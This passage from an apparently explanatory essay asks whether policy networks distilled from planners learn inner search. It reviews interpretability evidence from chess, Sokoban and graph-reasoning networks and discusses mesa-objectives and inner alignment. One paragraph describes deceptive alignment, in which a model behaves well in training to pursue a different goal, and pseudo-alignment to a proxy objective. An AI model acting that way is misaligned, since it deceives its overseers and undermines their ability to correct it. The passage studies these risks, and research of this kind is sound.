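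*Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* uses this point against the second premise. A program's length does not measure how long it takes to run. A program that sorts a list by shuffling it at random until it happens to be in order is very short, but useless for long lists. Gradient descent works within a fixed computational budget, such as 50 sequential steps of 100 million multiplications each. Any computation the network uses to compare plans is unavailable for better heuristics.

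The racing car's planner evaluates the model 100 times for each of its 1,200 candidates. If one evaluation takes 1,000 multiplications, this comes to 120 million per decision. A student with a million weights that uses each weight once has enough multiplications to evaluate ten candidates, which is about 3.3 bits of optimization, with none left for proposing good ones. The 100 predictions for each candidate must also be made in sequence, so a student with 20 layers would need a model that predicts several steps at once.

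Millidge adds, with some uncertainty, that current networks have a fixed number of layers and no support for branching, which makes a powerful search within one evaluation difficult. A reader replied that nobody knows what a direct optimizer requires, since the space of possible feed-forward networks is very large. Search could also extend over several evaluations if each one passes information to the next. Language models pass information by reading the text they have already written, and recurrent policies pass it through memory.

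The post's argument has limits that its author acknowledges. It doesn't apply to control, so a network might still learn to steer towards an outcome. It is weaker for random mazes and other tasks with few regularities, where no shortcut competes with search. It would also be weaker if future training methods had to compress a network's description, as evolution compresses the design of a brain into DNA.

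In the replies, a reader suggested that a network would most likely combine heuristics with an efficient search. The author agreed that there is a continuum, but wouldn't call a network very search-like if it took five steps of gradient descent from a good starting point, because the process that chose the starting point would have done most of the optimization.

Another exchange concerned AlphaZero's policy network, which is trained to predict the results of a tree search. The author expected that the network doesn't search but might misgeneralize like one that does. A reader replied that it is probably the clearest case of search among current systems. They concluded that they were using different definitions, and the author then described search as behaving, especially far from the training data, as if iterating over solutions. This description again depends on behaviour, but particularly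 in unfamiliar situations, where memorized answers should be easiest to tell apart from search.

A policy that controls a robot many times a second is unlikely to compare many long plans, mainly, I think, because its computation is limited. A deep chess network could still plausibly search over a few promising moves, because the task is varied and the moves it proposes are already good.

### Four tests for inner search

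The competing explanations predict different results in four kinds of experiment.

1. Give the network more computation without retraining it, for example by running a recurrent network for extra steps before it acts. A search can use the extra steps to examine more options, while a stored law gives the same answer.
2. Test the network on deeper problems than it trained on, such as mates in five after training on mates in up to three. A general search should extend to them until it runs out of computation, while memorized patterns should help much less.
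3. Change the goal. A network that searches should find good actions for the new goal at once, provided that the new goal reaches its representation of the objective. A law computed in advance for the old goal will continue to pursue the old one.
4. Find activations that represent a planned course of action, overwrite them with those for a different plan, and see whether the network's actions follow.

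Each test can mislead. Extra computation can help a diffusion student remove noise from a single plan without comparing it with any other. It can also fail to help a genuine search, as happened with MuZero's larger search budgets. Poor results on deeper problems are also ambiguous, because a network with few layers may still search, but only a few moves ahead.

A policy can adapt to a new goal without searching. If the target in the earlier example moves from 0 to g, the best command within the limits is (g − x)/2, and a network that has learned this formula will respond correctly to any new target without comparing commands. Changing the structure of the problem, for example by adding an obstacle, is a more informative test. But a network with no input for the new requirement will fail whether or not it searches.

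Overwriting a plan inside a network shows whether the network uses the plan, but not whether search produced it, since heuristics could have produced it instead. To establish search in the sense of Hubinger and colleagues, a researcher would have to find at least two candidate plans and their scores inside the network, then show that raising a rejected candidate's score makes the network choose it. That result would be strong evidence for both requirements, that the network compares candidates and that it represents an objective.

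*Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* (2026) also proposes tests based on interventions, to distinguish systems that merely appear to have goals from those with mechanisms that store them. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) are more sceptical. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, they examine attempts to infer goals from behaviour and from internal states, and conclude that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively. The example with z₁ and z₂ supports them on behaviour, because two unrelated objectives produce identical actions. Interventions can reveal more than behaviour, since changing a stored weight on effort would alter the actions of a planner that uses it, while a network without such a weight has none to change. But they still depend on the researcher interpreting the activations correctly.

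### What the answer implies for the objective

If a distilled policy does search, the objective its search optimizes (its mesa-objective) may differ from the planner's cost. Hubinger and colleagues call the problem of matching the mesa-objective to the base objective inner alignment, and that of matching the base objective to what the programmers want outer alignment. Distillation adds a step, because the student's base objective is the copying loss, and the planner's cost affects the student only through the planner's choices.

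Suppose the student in the one-dimensional example has an inner search that minimizes (u + x/2)², the squared distance from the planner's usual command. Within the limits on u, it acts exactly like the planner, which minimizes (x + u)² + u². Then an engineer fits a motor that is twice as strong, so that a command moves the position to x + 2u, and both systems receive the correct new model. Near the target, the planner switches to −0.4x, while the student stays at −0.5x, which makes the planner's objective 25 per cent higher. Because the two inner objectives give the same commands with the old motor, no amount of training data from it could have distinguished them.

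Hubinger and colleagues call a mesa-optimizer pseudo-aligned if its objective agrees with the base objective on the training data but not elsewhere. In their example, an agent receives a reward for reaching a door, and every door in its training mazes is red. It may acquire the objective of reaching red things. In a maze with blue doors, it would navigate skilfully to a red object instead. A policy without search could make the same mistake, but an inner search can find new routes to the wrong target in places where memorized movements would fail.

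Limits on computation make this mismatch more likely if a search does develop. A planner may score a plan by its result several seconds later. A fast student could save most of that work by scoring options on something easier to calculate, such as the distance to the next gate on a race course. Hubinger and colleagues describe such proxies as computation done in advance, and conclude that a penalty on running time makes mesa-optimizers less likely but makes those that do arise more likely to pursue a proxy. They also describe an extreme case, deceptive alignment, in which a capable model behaves well in training as a means to a different goal. The model would have to represent its own training process, which is hard to imagine in a network that maps joint angles to torques.

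Engineers can avoid part of the problem by keeping the planner and training the network only to predict costs or propose candidates. The objective is then at least partly visible in the planner's code. A learned value estimate can still be wrong in unfamiliar states, so the system may not pursue the intended goal there.

If the policy doesn't search, it has no mesa-objective in this sense, and the inner alignment problem as Hubinger and colleagues define it doesn't arise. Its failures are copying errors and misgeneralization, although a mesa-controller could still steer reliably towards the wrong outcome. The policy also contains no cost function for an engineer to read or edit.

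## What has been found inside trained networks

Several research groups have searched trained networks for look-ahead, meaning computation that represents future states or moves and uses them to choose the present action. Of the networks they studied, only the chess network learned by copying a planner. Results from the others show what networks can learn, but not what distillation tends to produce.

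| Network | Task | Training signal | Computation for one decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leela Chess Zero's policy network | Chess | Choices of a tree search | One pass through 15 layers |
| Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC) | Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle | Rewards from its own play | Nine layers in sequence, plus memory of earlier steps |
| Latent-reasoning transformers | Questions about paths in a graph | Correct answers | Six extra steps through 4 layers |

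### Reading and changing activations

A network's activations are the numbers its layers compute for an input. A probe is a small classifier researchers train to predict something from those activations, such as the move a player will make two turns later. If the probe works on new inputs, the activations contain the information, but the network may not use it. The probe may also do part of the computation itself, so for comparison researchers train the same probe on a network with random weights or on the raw input.

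Activation patching tests whether the network uses the information. A researcher runs the network on two inputs that differ in one detail, copies the activations at one place from the second run into the first, and lets the first run continue. If the output changes a lot, the network relied on what those activations held. Researchers can also set activations to zero (ablation) or add a vector that pushes the network towards a particular plan (steering).

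The chess experiments measure such effects in log odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability the network gives the correct move. A drop of 1.5 lowers a probability of 50 per cent to 18 per cent.

### Future moves in a distilled chess network

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies a Leela Chess Zero policy network with 109 million weights, without its tree search. Leela's developers trained this network on searches run with an earlier network, so it is a student in the sense used here. As in AlphaZero, its policy target was the search's visit counts for the immediate move. The target did not include later moves, so if the network represents them, that is probably because they help predict the search's choice.

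The network is a transformer that keeps a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares. Components called attention heads copy information between squares. Researchers can therefore study which square holds a piece of information and where it goes next.

Jenner and colleagues wanted positions in which look-ahead was likely to matter, so they started with 900,000 puzzles from the website Lichess. Each had a single winning move and a known best line of at least three moves, the third being the player's follow-up to the opponent's reply. They kept the 22,500 puzzles that the larger Leela network could solve and a smaller one could not. For patching, they altered each board slightly, for instance by removing a piece, and kept alterations that changed the larger network's choice but barely affected the smaller network.

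Jenner and colleagues found that, in layer 10, patching the square where the third move would land lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. Patching the most influential of the 61 squares with no special role in each puzzle lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average. In the last layers, the square where the first move lands mattered most.

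One attention head in layer 12 seems to carry the information between these two squares. The network has about 1.5 million attention weights for each position. Zeroing the single weight in this head that links the third move's square to the first move's square lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10 per cent of puzzles. Zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights had much less effect.

Other heads link squares according to how chess pieces move. Of the network's 360 heads, 22 mainly link squares that are a knight's move apart, and similar heads exist for bishops and rooks. Jenner and colleagues blocked the information leaving the third move's square through the heads for the type of piece that would be standing there. This lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60 per cent of the longer puzzles, while blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect. The network therefore seems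 to compute what the piece could do from a square it has not yet reached.

A probe identified the landing square of the third move in 92 per cent of puzzles, compared with 15 per cent on a copy of the network with random weights. The patching and ablation results show that the network uses this information.

The choice of puzzles limits how far the result extends. Only 2.5 per cent of the original puzzles passed the filters, and Jenner and colleagues do not claim that the network looks ahead in ordinary positions. The filters also favoured sacrifices. The opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move in 83 per cent of the selected puzzles, compared with 47 per cent before filtering. The effects were weaker in the selected puzzles where the reply landed on a different square.

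Jenner and colleagues also studied only the best line, so they could not tell whether the network compares it with others. A network that has learned a common combination, such as a knight sacrifice followed by a rook checkmate, could represent the rook's future square without considering alternatives.

### Longer lines and alternative moves

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) used the same methods on the same network to look for the fifth and seventh moves, the player's third and fourth. Probes could find the landing squares of both, but accuracy fell for later moves, and for the seventh it was low, though still higher than that of a probe on a random network. This fits the results of Miłosz and colleagues, whose Leela network solved fewer mates as they got longer.

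Patching the fifth move's square had a strong effect in some puzzles and almost none in others. The effect was strongest when the opponent had just captured the piece the player had moved, and weakest when the fifth move captured the piece the opponent had just moved. The head in layer 12 that carries information back from the third move also does so from the fifth. It seems to respond to the pattern of captures rather than to how far ahead the move is, which suggests a general mechanism instead of a separate rule for each depth. The head is most important in lines that end in checkmate, while another head in the same layer matters more in longer lines that don't.

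Cruz then tested whether the network represents alternative lines, using 609 puzzles with two good first moves that the network gave a probability of about one half each. In each puzzle, the first and third moves of the two lines landed on four different squares. Patching the third move's square in one line often made the network more likely to choose the first move of the other line. The network therefore represents two lines at once, and both affect its choice.

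This is the best evidence that a distilled network compares options, but a simpler explanation is possible. Move probabilities have to add up to one, so anything that lowers the probability of one move raises the others. The network could evaluate each line independently and compare them only at the output, where any policy network compares all legal moves. This could still count as choosing among scored options, but a choice between two lines supplies only one bit of optimization. Most of the optimization would have happened in selecting those two lines from all the possible ones. Cruz also says that the experiments can't distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

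### When the network finds a move and plays another

Look-ahead inside a network affects its behaviour only if the result determines the output. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) determined which move the same Leela network would choose after each layer by removing the contributions of all later layers. In some puzzles, a middle layer ranks the winning move first but the final output does not. Using the filters of Jenner and colleagues, they found 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles, compared with 23,601 that the network solves.

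The look-ahead mechanism seems to work normally in forgotten puzzles. Patching gave the same pattern as in solved puzzles, with somewhat smaller effects, and a probe identified the third move with up to 79 per cent accuracy, compared with 90 per cent in solved puzzles. Of the forgotten puzzles, 87 per cent involve a sacrifice, and in 68 per cent the network plays a quiet move instead of the solution. Sandmann and colleagues suggest that the late layers favour safe moves and override the line found earlier.

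Sandmann and colleagues tested this by steering the network. Stockfish 8, an older version of the chess program, judges positions with a hand-written formula that includes measures of threats and king safety. The researchers calculated which direction in the activations makes the network give more weight to the opponent's threats, then shifted the activations the opposite way near the end of the network. The network then solved 71.7 per cent of the forgotten puzzles. On 10,000 general puzzles, the share solved rose from 88.6 to 92.4 per cent, although the network failed 129 that it had previously solved.

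With steering, the network also solved 34 per cent of the general puzzles that no layer had solved before, so the steering did more than remove an override. Puzzles reward aggressive moves, so any change that makes the network more aggressive is likely to raise its score on them. The late layers also help in ordinary play. In a tournament between policies read from different layers, the full network was rated 2,268 and the policy read one layer earlier was rated 1,670.

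To test whether the teacher caused these mistakes, Sandmann and colleagues ran the search that produces Leela's training targets on the forgotten puzzles. On average, 93.1 per cent of its visits went to the correct move. The student therefore failed to reproduce a good teacher, even though the correct answer was present inside the student. The researchers think these positions most likely never appeared in the student's training.

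The forgotten puzzles also provide evidence on whether the network chooses by an internal score. In 97 per cent of them, the network's value estimate was higher after the correct move than after the move it chose, so a planner that tried both moves and compared the estimates would have found the right one. The policy doesn't reliably do this within a single evaluation, even though it shares most of its layers with the value estimate.

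### Plans in a Sokoban network

In Sokoban, a player must push four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. The player can't pull boxes, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced the DRC network for this kind of task in 2019. They trained it with model-free reinforcement learning, which adjusts a network according to the rewards it receives. The network had no planner to copy and no built-in model of the game. It solves more levels when it processes the first board several times before moving, which suggests planning but could have other explanations.

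Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for plans in the network's activations, which form a grid with the same layout as the board. They trained linear probes to predict, from the activations at a single square, whether a box would later leave that square and in which direction. Other probes predicted the direction from which the player would next step onto the square. Both kinds did far better than similar probes that received only the board, and their combined predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

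When Bush and colleagues made the network wait for five steps before moving, the predicted routes became more accurate as it computed. Routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, often several at once, and some changed after running into an obstacle. Bush and colleagues compare this to a parallel bidirectional search, but they support the comparison only with examples. They also examined the network at many points during training and found that it began to benefit from extra thinking steps at about the time the plans became readable.

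To test whether the network acts on these plans, Bush and colleagues built 200 levels in which the player could take a short or a long route, and another 200 with two such routes for a box. The network normally takes the short route. They added vectors from the probes to the activations to mark the short route as unused and point towards the long one. Depending on the layer, the player then took the long route in 90 to 99 per cent of attempts, and the box did so in 56 to 81 per cent. With random vectors of similar size, the player took the long route in about 30 per cent of attempts and the box in 4 to 32 per cent.

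In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) tested a DRC on hard levels. They distinguished a plan (a sequence of future actions) from a search, which compares several plans. Their box probe predicted more than 90 per cent of box moves 50 steps in advance. Editing the activations with this probe redirected a box as intended in 49 per cent of cases. This rose to 82.5 per cent when they tried all alternative directions and counted any success that did not create an obvious dead end.

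The probe for the player's direction predicted fairly well, but editing with it changed the action as intended in only 7 per cent of cases, or 21 per cent by the more generous measure. A probe can therefore predict an action well without giving researchers a reliable way to control it.

The network also takes extra steps to compute. Early in a level, it sometimes walks the player in a circle without touching a box, although each step lowers the score by 0.1 points. Forcing the network to take six thinking steps at the start removed about three quarters of these early circles. When Taufeeque and colleagues replaced a circle with the same number of thinking steps, the next 30 moves stayed the same in at least 60 per cent of levels. Training thus produced a policy that does more computation before making irreversible moves.

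Taufeeque and colleagues concluded with low confidence that the network does not search, in the sense of generating and comparing several plans. They could not find a value for each plan in the activations, and the thinking time a level needed was unrelated to the number of positions examined by A*, a standard search algorithm.

### How the Sokoban network builds a route

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, revised this picture by studying the weights directly. The DRC's hidden state has 96 channels, each a grid of activations the size of the board. They found that 59 are path channels, most of them tied to one direction of movement. If the value at a square is high in a box channel for "right", a box on that square will move right. Clearing the stored values in all 59 path channels reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6 per cent, while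 clearing the other 37 reduced it by 10.5 per cent.

The network builds a route as follows:

1. Filters that read the board switch on short path segments beside the boxes, the player and the targets.
2. Other filters extend these segments at each round of computation, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. The filters that continue in a straight line are stronger than those that turn, so a route tends to turn only where it can't go straight on.
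3. Walls and targets add negative values, which stop segments from running through them.
4. The extension filters also carry negative values back along a segment. A route that leads to an obstacle therefore fades, and another can replace it.
5. If segments in several directions compete for the same square, each one suppresses the others until only the strongest remains.
6. A few other channels read the direction at the player's square and pass it on to the output.

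To test the fifth step, Taufeeque and colleagues gave the network a level with two equally good routes. Both routes appeared at first, then one suppressed the other. When they removed the weights connecting the two directions, both routes stayed active. Separate channels store moves that are needed later, which lets two boxes cross the same square in different directions at different times.

Understanding the mechanism also let the researchers get the network, which had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, to solve a 40-by-40 level by making its extension filters 1.4 times stronger. They found the same main features in four other networks trained from different random starting weights.

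### Is the Sokoban network a mesa-optimizer?

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* claims that the DRC shows mesa-optimizers exist. By the definition of Hubinger and colleagues, a mesa-optimizer must search through possible plans and have an objective represented inside the network.

The evidence for search is fairly strong. Several partial routes exist at the same time, bad ones fade, and the stronger of two competing routes wins. The 2024 paper had looked for this kind of competition without success. But the strength of a route does not measure how good its result would be. Routes that connect a box to its target sooner tend to win, and built-in biases, such as a slight preference for down over right, can settle ties. The process is like water spreading through a maze from both ends, where the first connection reveals a short route without any route's length being measured. Standard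 shortest-path algorithms work in a similar way, so the process counts as search under Wentworth's broad definition, but only loosely under a definition that requires scoring each candidate.

There is weaker evidence that the network represents an objective. Some channels mark the targets, and routes grow from them, so the network represents where the boxes should go. Taufeeque and colleagues argue that the path channels also work like a learned value function, since targets contribute positive values, obstacles contribute negative ones, and the network takes the route with the higher value. However, the training reward subtracts 0.1 for every step, and the path channels contain nothing that corresponds to this penalty. The preference for short routes comes only from how fast the route segments grow. Taufeeque and colleagues used this to make the network take the longer of two routes.

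They interpret this as a harmless difference between the network's own objective and its training reward, but it also gives reason to doubt that the network has an explicit objective. A planner that scored routes by length would not choose the longer one because its segments happened to connect first. A more direct test of whether the network acts on a stored goal would be to edit the activations that mark a target and check whether the boxes go to the new place.

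The DRC is therefore a strong example of learned planning and a borderline mesa-optimizer. It learned from rewards, so it is weak evidence of how often copying a planner would produce the same mechanism. Its memory lets it work on one plan over many steps, but memory may not be necessary for having a plan, because Bush and colleagues and the 2024 paper both found signs of internal plans in a Sokoban network without it.

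### Networks that learn to search a graph, and networks that don't

In *Not All Thinking Is Created Equal*, Cheng and Zhang (2026) compared networks with the same architecture but different ways of using extra computation. Each problem is a list of statements of the form "A is B", which describe a graph, and the network must identify which of two candidates can be reached from a starting point. Training problems needed chains of 3 to 6 statements, and test problems needed 7 to 12.

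They trained five versions of a small four-layer transformer from random weights. The first answered immediately. The second was trained on the shortest proofs as well as the answers, and wrote out a proof before answering. The third received six identical blank inputs before answering. The last two used latent reasoning, which feeds the network's output vector back in as its next input for six steps without turning it into words. One of these still had access to the problem when answering, while the other, the bottleneck version, had only the six vectors.

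Most versions did well on problems of the training length, and the two latent ones were nearly perfect. On longer problems, the latent versions stayed ahead, and the version that wrote proofs did worst. Cheng and Zhang found that the three non-latent versions relied on shortcuts. For example, fewer statements in the training problems usually named the correct candidate as the thing reached. When they changed this while keeping the correct answer the same, the accuracy of the immediate-answer and blank-input versions changed sharply. The proof-writing version was sensitive to a similar cue when it chose its first step.

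The proof-writing version is the closest of the five to a distilled policy, because it trained on finished solutions like those a planner would supply. The proofs show the correct path but not the branches a search would have to reject, so a network can learn to predict the path from superficial cues. This is one small experiment, and the result might be different if the teacher's rejected options were also recorded.

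The bottleneck version appears to have learned a forward search, tracking which points it can reach from the start. Cheng and Zhang tested this by switching two links at a chosen depth in the graph, which reversed the correct answer, and then copying the latent vector at one step from the altered problem into the original. Copying an early vector could reverse the model's answer if the switched links were near the start, while deeper switches had an effect only at later steps, as expected if the search moves outwards through the graph. The search does not advance exactly one link per step, since six steps were enough for chains of up to 12, and using five or seven steps made little difference.

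Eight of the network's 20 main components account for most of this process. With only these eight active in the recurrent steps, the network gave the same answer as the complete one on 90.9 per cent of longer problems. With a random set of eight, it did so on 55.8 per cent, close to guessing between two candidates. The network therefore learned an algorithm that works beyond its training depth, but it answers a yes-or-no question about reachability and does not rank plans by cost, so it supports learned search more than a learned objective.

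*Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proves that a simplified transformer can learn depth-first search from rewards alone. The agent explores a hidden tree with a goal at the end of one branch, and receives a reward only for reaching it. After training, one attention head tracks which branches the agent has already tried, and another detects dead ends and sends it back. Training on trees one and two levels deep is enough for success on deeper ones. But the agent searches by moving through the tree, much as Levine and colleagues' robot arm slides a peg around until it finds the slot. No single evaluation of the network has to compare several branches, so this result doesn't show that the network can search before it acts.

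### Testing a distilled controller

None of these experiments examined a continuous-control policy distilled from MPPI, CEM or another MPC controller. The methods could apply to one, but a robot's state usually has no squares or graph points that researchers can match activations to. Marquez Julbe et al. and Loquercio et al. trained their student policies on whole planned trajectories, so a probe that found future positions in the activations would mostly confirm that the students had learned their training targets. Finding the third move in Leela's activations is more informative because the chess network's policy target contained only the first move.

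A better test for a drone would use two scenes with nearly identical depth images, but in which one of the routes past an obstacle leads to a collision. If patching the activations for the blocked route made the drone choose it, researchers would know that the network represents that route as an option and uses information about its result. They would also need scenes from ordinary flights, since scenes picked for their difficulty would exaggerate how often the network looks ahead. Even if the network represented both routes and their results, its later layers could still choose the wrong one, as the forgotten chess puzzles suggest.
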